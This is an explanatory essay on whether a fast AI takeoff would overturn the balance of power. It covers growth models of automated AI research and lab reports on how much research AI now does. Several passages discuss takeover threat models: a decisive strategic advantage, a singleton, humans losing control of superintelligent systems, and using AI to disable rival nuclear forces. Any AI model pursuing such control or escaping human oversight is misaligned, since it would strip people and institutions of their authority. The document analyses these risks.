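# Would a sudden leap in AI capability overturn the balance of power? The arguments and evidence on fast takeoff

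## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence, once it roughly matched human ability, would far surpass it too quickly for governments, armies and competing firms to respond. Many people who expect this also expect it to upset the balance of power. They think whoever controlled the first such system would gain an overwhelming lead, and existing states and alliances could no longer enforce their will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief in an overwhelming lead the "dominance doctrine". The paper contrasts it with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks without giving any one actor the means to prevail over everyone else.

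Some people who reject the hypothesis still expect very capable AI systems soon, but they think these will follow a long series of weaker ones that rivals can copy and institutions can get used to.

### Three claims in one

The political version of the hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI capability rises abruptly (the capability jump). The second is that whoever leads in AI turns that capability into military, economic or political power (the conversion). The third is that existing authority then fails before anything replaces it (the collapse).

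Suppose that in March a company has an AI system about as good as its own researchers, and that by June this system has built a successor that outperforms every scientist alive. That is a capability jump by any standard, but the company may still convert very little of it into power. The new system can design a missile interceptor in an afternoon, but a factory has to build it. A government can order the company's chip and electricity suppliers to stop, and by October two competitors have systems just as good. If instead the government takes the company over in June and uses the system to disable other countries' nuclear forces before anyone catches up, the conversion has succeeded. The old balance of power is then gone, but there has been no collapse, because the defeated countries' tax offices, courts and police open as usual the next morning, under governments that now accept terms from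 abroad.

Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued about how large a leap a team would need to overturn the balance of power. They started from the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this too demanding, because the team would only have to beat the armies of the northern hemisphere, which are much smaller than the world economy. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But he allowed that if AI research capacity suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. This would depend on the change being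 fast and unexpected, and without rapid change Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes from AI capability to power in the wider literature. One is economic growth, as machines replace scarce human labour and speed up science. The other is through weapons and military organisation. Forecasts of the economic effect differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6% to output over ten years, while others expect growth well above 10% every year. Negele and colleagues note that inventions that suddenly shift the military balance have been rare. They don't consider either route inevitable.

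Writers have developed the argument for a collapse in much less detail. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains the most relevant premise, that the world would have to settle enormous questions far faster than human institutions are designed to. That is a good reason to expect institutions to cope badly, but showing that they would collapse takes a further argument, because many governments have coped badly with wars and depressions and kept governing.

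### AGI, superintelligence and the decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans, but definitions differ widely. Negele and colleagues count only "economically useful cognitive work". The company OpenAI refers to most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows how much wording can change forecasts. In one survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, while the same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour.

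Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Amadori and colleagues observe that some writers reserve the word for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence, so its length depends on how both terms are defined. A writer who sets a low bar for AGI and a high bar for superintelligence will describe a longer takeoff than one who does the opposite, even if both expect the same machines in the same years.

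The third term, decisive strategic advantage, is Bostrom's. His book, as quoted in the LessWrong essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, defines it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder might choose not to use it. Such an advantage requires far more than having the strongest army, because the holder must be able to overpower all rivals combined. Public advocates of an AI race tend to use milder terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, of "a decisive economic and military advantage". A state with robust military superiority would still lack a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense if it faced a nuclear-armed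 opponent that it dared not attack.

### A vacuum and a monopoly

A power vacuum exists when those who held authority can no longer exercise it and nobody has yet replaced them. A monopoly of power is the opposite condition, in which one actor controls everything that matters. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Writers on AI and power often shift from one condition to the other, first arguing that one actor would be overwhelmingly strong and then warning that nobody would govern.

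If the leader takes over at once, there is no power vacuum. A vacuum requires a period in which the old authorities have lost control and the leader cannot or will not replace them. This might happen if the leader itself became unstable, and Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could maintain its internal stability. They also describe an "extinction doctrine", according to which humans lose control of superintelligent systems altogether. That outcome is hard to classify as a vacuum, because no human would be in charge but the AI systems might be.

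Negele and colleagues describe a less dramatic possibility, a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers" in which many countries depend on foreign systems for their growth and lose bargaining power as a result. The governments of those countries would still collect taxes and pass laws, but with less freedom to choose which ones. Such a world might contain several AGI-makers, and would then have neither a vacuum nor a monopoly.

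### Two measures of speed

Bostrom classifies takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists his three bands: fast takes minutes to days, moderate takes months to years, and slow takes decades to centuries. Sarma and colleagues describe the present-day case for rapid takeoff as years of progress compressed into months or weeks. Months belong to Bostrom's moderate band and weeks fall between fast and moderate, so "fast takeoff" can now cover anything from minutes to months.

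Christiano proposed an economic test instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. The word "slow" is misleading here, because output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates the point with a small model. The model assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output held at 100, the model gives the following figures.

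| Year | Human output | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Output rises from 101 to 200 in the four years before it, just short of double, and slight growth in human output would close the gap. By Christiano's test this is therefore a slow takeoff, although AI goes from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as humans. Output would have grown only about 50% in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. In this model, the line between slow and fast takeoff lies where AI output roughly triples each year, and takeoffs on either side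 of it would feel sudden to anyone living through them.

Bostrom's time-based measure and Christiano's economic test can also give different results for the same events. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities might advance rapidly inside a laboratory before it deploys anything. Superintelligence could then exist for months while world output hardly moved, and a rival government watching economic statistics would get no warning. For questions of power, Bostrom's measure is probably the better guide to how much time rivals have, and Christiano's to whether they would see anything coming. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses an intermediate measure, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked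 for historical precedents, cautions that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened at all are generally ambiguous.

None of these measures depends on when AGI arrives. Takeoff would be late but fast if AGI arrived in 2070 and superintelligence followed within a week, and early but gradual if AGI arrived in 2028 and superintelligence in 2050. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with very early dates that they consider compatible with a gradual takeoff. The term "slow takeoff" can be confusing. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the writer admits to having long understood it as a takeoff that takes more calendar time, when its users meant a smooth one, and leans towards expecting a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time.

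### The dispute up to 2018

The core argument goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The online chapter *The Intelligence Explosion* reproduces the passage. Good described the feedback loop but did not estimate its speed or say who would control the machine.

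In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson added the question of location, meaning whether a takeoff would happen within a single project, in what became known as the Foom debate. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve itself until it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson found it implausible that one project could quickly match the capacity of everybody else, and asked why, by the same reasoning, earlier tools that help people build better tools had not caused explosions.

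Bostrom's 2014 book linked the speed of a takeoff to the balance of power. Besides the time bands and the decisive strategic advantage, he introduced "crossover", the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace laid out his argument in ten numbered steps and did not think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that either growth would already be explosive before crossover or crossover would be near.

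Christiano's 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" shifted the debate to the years before superintelligence, when he expected weaker AI systems to transform the world. Although he is a leading gradualist, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The evidence since then is uneven across the three claims. Growth models of automated research, the laboratories' reports on how much of their research AI now does, and the record of forecasters bear mainly on the capability jump. Aschenbrenner's strategic argument supports the conversion, and two real cases can be set against it, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, dispute both the jump and the conversion. There is no comparable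 case for the collapse. The only material on it is a proposal for deterrence between AI powers, which concerns the conflict that even the prospect of a decisive lead might cause, and RAND's scenarios of who would hold power after AGI.

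## The feedback model of automated AI research

Economists and AI researchers have since turned Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, into growth models that estimate its speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues make the most prominent case that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They want governments to prepare now.

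The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. They also include Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Anton Korinek, who built several of the growth models the paper relies on, so the paper isn't an independent check on those models.

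Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods that determine how much a developer gets out of its chips. A company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because factories and data centres have to be built.

### Copies of a researcher

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. A day's work could take ten times more or fewer tokens,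 so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts everything OpenAI's chips can generate, so a company that ran the whole workforce would have no computing capacity left for its customers. A tenth of the middle estimate would still be 2 million researchers, far more than any laboratory employs. It is unclear how much they would achieve, because copies of one system may duplicate each other's work and some research has to happen in sequence.

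The automated researchers would then increase their own numbers. If they found a way to run the same AI on half the compute, the company could run twice as many of them on the same chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

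### The threshold

Ideas also get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. An explosion therefore depends on whether the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. The standard measure is the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

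The model behind r has one main equation. If A is the level of software and E is research effort, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how well research effort adds up when many people work at once. In general r = λ/β. In the simplest case λ is 1, so that twice the effort produces twice the progress, and r is 1/β.

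Full automation makes E proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many AI researchers. This follows directly when the gains let each system run on less compute. If the gains make the systems smarter instead of more numerous, Chan and colleagues have to assume that an improvement in software increases the effective workforce by the same proportion, which they admit is questionable.

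The threshold follows from how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce doing this research is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. The time required is the amount of research divided by the size of the workforce, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

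At r = 1.5 the second doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the first, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.7 it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Starting from a first doubling of four months, the model gives these lengths in months:

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
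| Second | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| Sixth | 1.3 | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| All six | 15 | 24 | 57 |

All three columns end with software 64 times as efficient as at the start. Progress continues at a steady exponential rate at r = 1 and keeps slowing at r = 0.7. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, 4 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 19 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient in the second year. In practice, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

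### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. With these values, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last, so the pace of progress rises by 31% each time. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. The calculation uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software advances alone take to double training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress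 at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ value of 1.40 is strange. It means that doubling research effort produces about 2.6 times the progress, whereas Charles Jones, the economist who introduced this kind of equation in 1995, assumed that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on λ. It depends more on how long r stays high. Software has to become about 360 times as efficient, without r falling, before the speed-up reaches tenfold. The same equation reaches infinity only about two months later, so the forecast is close to the point where the model has to break down.

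### Why a burst doesn't need r above 1

The 17-month calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of researchers. That gain could be large even if r were below 1.

Suppose that r is 0.7 and that full automation multiplies useful research effort by ten. The next doubling of software efficiency would then take 12 days instead of four months. Each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, and after eight of them progress would be roughly back to its old speed. Those eight doublings would take just over 11 months in total, compared with 32 months at the old speed.

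Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the initial speed-up, the later returns to research and the remaining room for efficiency gains as separate quantities. They estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. For a government with a year to respond, a burst of progress that later slowed might be as hard to handle as a true explosion.

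### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the simple model puts no limit on how many tests they can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If researchers can do little without experiments, a laboratory that adds a million automated researchers but no chips will mostly lengthen the wait to run them.

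More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also lets a company train a more powerful system on the same chips. If experiments are informative only when they keep up with the scale of that system, the two effects cancel out and the company can run no more useful experiments than before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way.

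One argument is that automated AI research might not need many large experiments. Researchers already use very small systems to predict the behaviour of large ones, and automated researchers might get better at this or find methods that need fewer tests. However, some ideas prove useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, brings large gains when compute is high but fairly small gains when it is low.

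Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter by measuring how readily laboratories substitute researchers for experimental compute when relative prices change. Both co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which describes their results as inconclusive. Nothing in I. J. Good's argument answers this objection, and the modern reply relies largely on research methods that nobody has yet demonstrated at the frontier.

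### The data behind r

The same problem affects the historical estimates of r. AI companies acquired chips rapidly during the period the data cover, so some of the progress that economists attribute to better software may have depended on more compute. If so, r would be lower for an automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips than the historical estimates imply.

In a rough calculation, a small change in estimated efficiency growth can move r across the threshold. In steady growth, r, the return to research, equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of frontier systems to tenfold a year for the whole development process. They also cite annual growth of two- to threefold in staff and 3.3-fold in chips. If total research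 effort tripled each year, r would be 0.8 with efficiency growth of 2.5-fold, 1.1 with 3.5-fold and 2.1 with tenfold. All three values of r would be lower for a laboratory that could add researchers but no chips.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published in a subfield, which can miss workers in neighbouring fields whose ideas also drove progress. Most estimates also measure training efficiency, although the number of automated researchers depends more directly on how efficiently developers can run a trained system.

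Some of the errors probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training. They also count only the quantity of research labour, although an exceptional researcher may have ideas that no number of mediocre ones would. The equation itself is unproven at these speeds, because economists have tested it on industries that improve by a few percent a year.

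The companies could reduce much of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. The researchers found no public data on how much compute the companies use to run AI for research.

### Tasks that resist automation

AI might do most of a laboratory's work, but the remaining work could still limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many complementary tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. Capability is the size of that share, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of a given amount of compute on the tasks it can do.

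If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency can raise research output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what humans produce alone. Here σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. This limit is about 6 when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. It rises steeply because the same human staff can concentrate on fewer tasks.

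Incomplete automation therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, provided the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. But greater capability isn't enough on its own, because AI that could do more tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires the returns on capability and the returns on efficiency to each exceed 1, however high the other is.

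To estimate capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every four to seven months. Combining this trend with the distribution of task lengths gives a return on capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return on efficiency is only 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52).

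An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is probably too high as an overall estimate, because the model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion in cases where the simulation produces one.

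Cunningham and colleagues describe another way uneven automation could cut an acceleration short. Suppose that training a system takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could also improve the other process. They consider such "growth spurts" likely, because AI probably helps more with work whose results are easy to check.

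### The length of one cycle

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different criticism of the models' mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equation for dA/dt treats feedback as instantaneous, so every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and proves that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date.

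His proof is that if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to capability, so the total is finite too, however large the individual gains are. An asymptote is possible only if the cycle times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Cycles that start at a year and halve in length each time would meet this condition, because they add up to two years. Cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. The total gain in capability must also grow without limit, but the gain per cycle needn't increase.

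Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at three months or more. They suggest that developers could keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, or reduce the training each new system needs, but they don't know how far either method can go. Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper on the software explosion also considered AI that shortens its own training, but didn't assume this could continue indefinitely.

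Growth can still accelerate greatly even if the cycle has a minimum length. In the scenario Ord finds plausible, AI first shortens the cycle from human to machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential while the cycle is shrinking. Once the cycle reaches its minimum, growth continues at a steady but much higher exponential rate, then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

The proof does little to weaken the forecast of a tenfold speed-up, because few people who use these models expect capability to become infinite. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would deliver a decade of progress every year. His result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to identify an explosion from early data. If the exact form of the equation is unknown, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because growth that looks unstoppable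 over one range may weaken over the next.

### Loops beyond software

AI can also speed up research on chips, and the revenue from AI can pay for more of them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two loops in AI development that could drive an explosion, besides the software loop, which it treats as the classic case. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

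Loops that would each fade out alone can cross the threshold together. Cunningham and colleagues explain the condition in terms of a table of responses, one for each pair of inputs, which shows how much a 1% increase in one input raises the rate at which another improves. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8%, and that the same holds for hardware. Neither can sustain an acceleration alone, because each figure is below 1. If a 1% improvement in either one also raises the other's rate of progress by 0.3%, the combined strength is 1.1 and both accelerate. (The mathematical name for the combined strength is the dominant eigenvalue of the table.)

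Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. The result held even when some tasks resisted automation, as long as automation advanced fast enough. Six years is much longer than the 17 months in the software calculation and, for most purposes, gives governments and rivals enough time to react. Ord's objection applies here too, because the end point is again a mathematical infinity. The more useful finding is that modest automation elsewhere can make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself.

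### Why today's loop can be too weak

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now contributes enough to research to keep progress accelerating with no further growth in human staff or compute. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. The feedback loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would need to be, though they see signs that it is strengthening.

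These numbers are provisional. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The feedback loop could be too weak to cause an explosion today and still cause one after full automation. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of the loop is the return to research, r, multiplied by the share of each software improvement that comes back as additional research effort. The whole improvement comes back when AI does all of the research, so the strength equals r, but only part of it comes back while humans still do much of the work. If r is 1.4 and half of each improvement comes back, the strength is 0.7 and progress slows. With the same r and full automation, the strength is 1.4 and progress accelerates. At this r, the strength reaches the threshold of 1 when about 71% of each improvement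 comes back.

Chan and colleagues accept the finding about the present, citing an earlier version of the Cunningham paper. They expect the gap to close as laboratories automate more of their work. This is a forecast about automation, and knowing r would not show whether it is correct. If r is below 1 on a fixed stock of chips, even full automation won't produce a self-sustaining software explosion, though it could produce a burst of progress.

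### What would accelerate

Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become superb at optimising training code, and perhaps at mathematics and programming in general, without improving as quickly at running a business or planning a military campaign.

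Training data are one reason to expect such a gap. Chan and colleagues note that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around the shortage by letting systems attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, since a computer can check a proof or a program in moments. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. Ord argues that most feedback models define A as efficiency, so strictly speaking they describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and that even unlimited labour of today's kind might not excel at tasks whose results are hard to score.

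AI progress might also accelerate across the whole industry instead of within one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the feedback model to several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make the field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Capability could then rise very fast without putting any one laboratory far ahead.

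## What AI laboratories report about AI doing their research

The growth models describe what would happen once AI had taken over most AI research. Whether AI has already started to speed up that research is an empirical question, and outsiders have little evidence on it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

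The most direct estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. This speed-up is substantial but far smaller than the tenfold one in the growth models. The companies' own figures on code, agents and research tasks look more dramatic, but most don't measure the speed of progress.

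### Code and staff surveys

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic first released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers only code that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

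The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. The company would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes can't have been worth four years of progress.

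Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold rise in code implies for research. If every piece of research needed coding and thinking in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time on each, then even instant coding would only double both their research and the code they write. An eightfold rise in code is hard to reconcile with that assumption. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

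Kwa's result assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line written before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. As an example of how the assumption could fail, one reader of his note said that their team now tests more product ideas in code because testing has become easier, but finds good ones about as often as before.

Staff surveys have the same problem, but worse. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, answers to informal polls on the company's Slack ran as high as twelve times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's faster work needn't speed up a whole company. In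 an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised another staff survey for its sample size and framing.

### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI handles large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

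Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the starting share at less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or higher, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work.

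Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if the tasks Claude leads matter least or if supervising Claude takes up much of the time saved.

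In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each had matched a human researcher, progress should have far more than doubled, so the agents were evidently much less capable than that.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of what the agent achieves.

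OpenAI also found that agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths between January and July, counting only tasks whose outcome an automated classifier could determine. People still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI then sorted the agents' output using a list of research activities from the research organisation Epoch AI. Output in every category had grown since January, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

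The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's compute had also grown considerably, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

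The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative and shows that, on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score, Claude went from slightly below a skilled human's result to far above it in under a year.

Anthropic has also tried agents on a research problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to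 full-scale models.

Judgement about what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic selected 129 moments in real work sessions because the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

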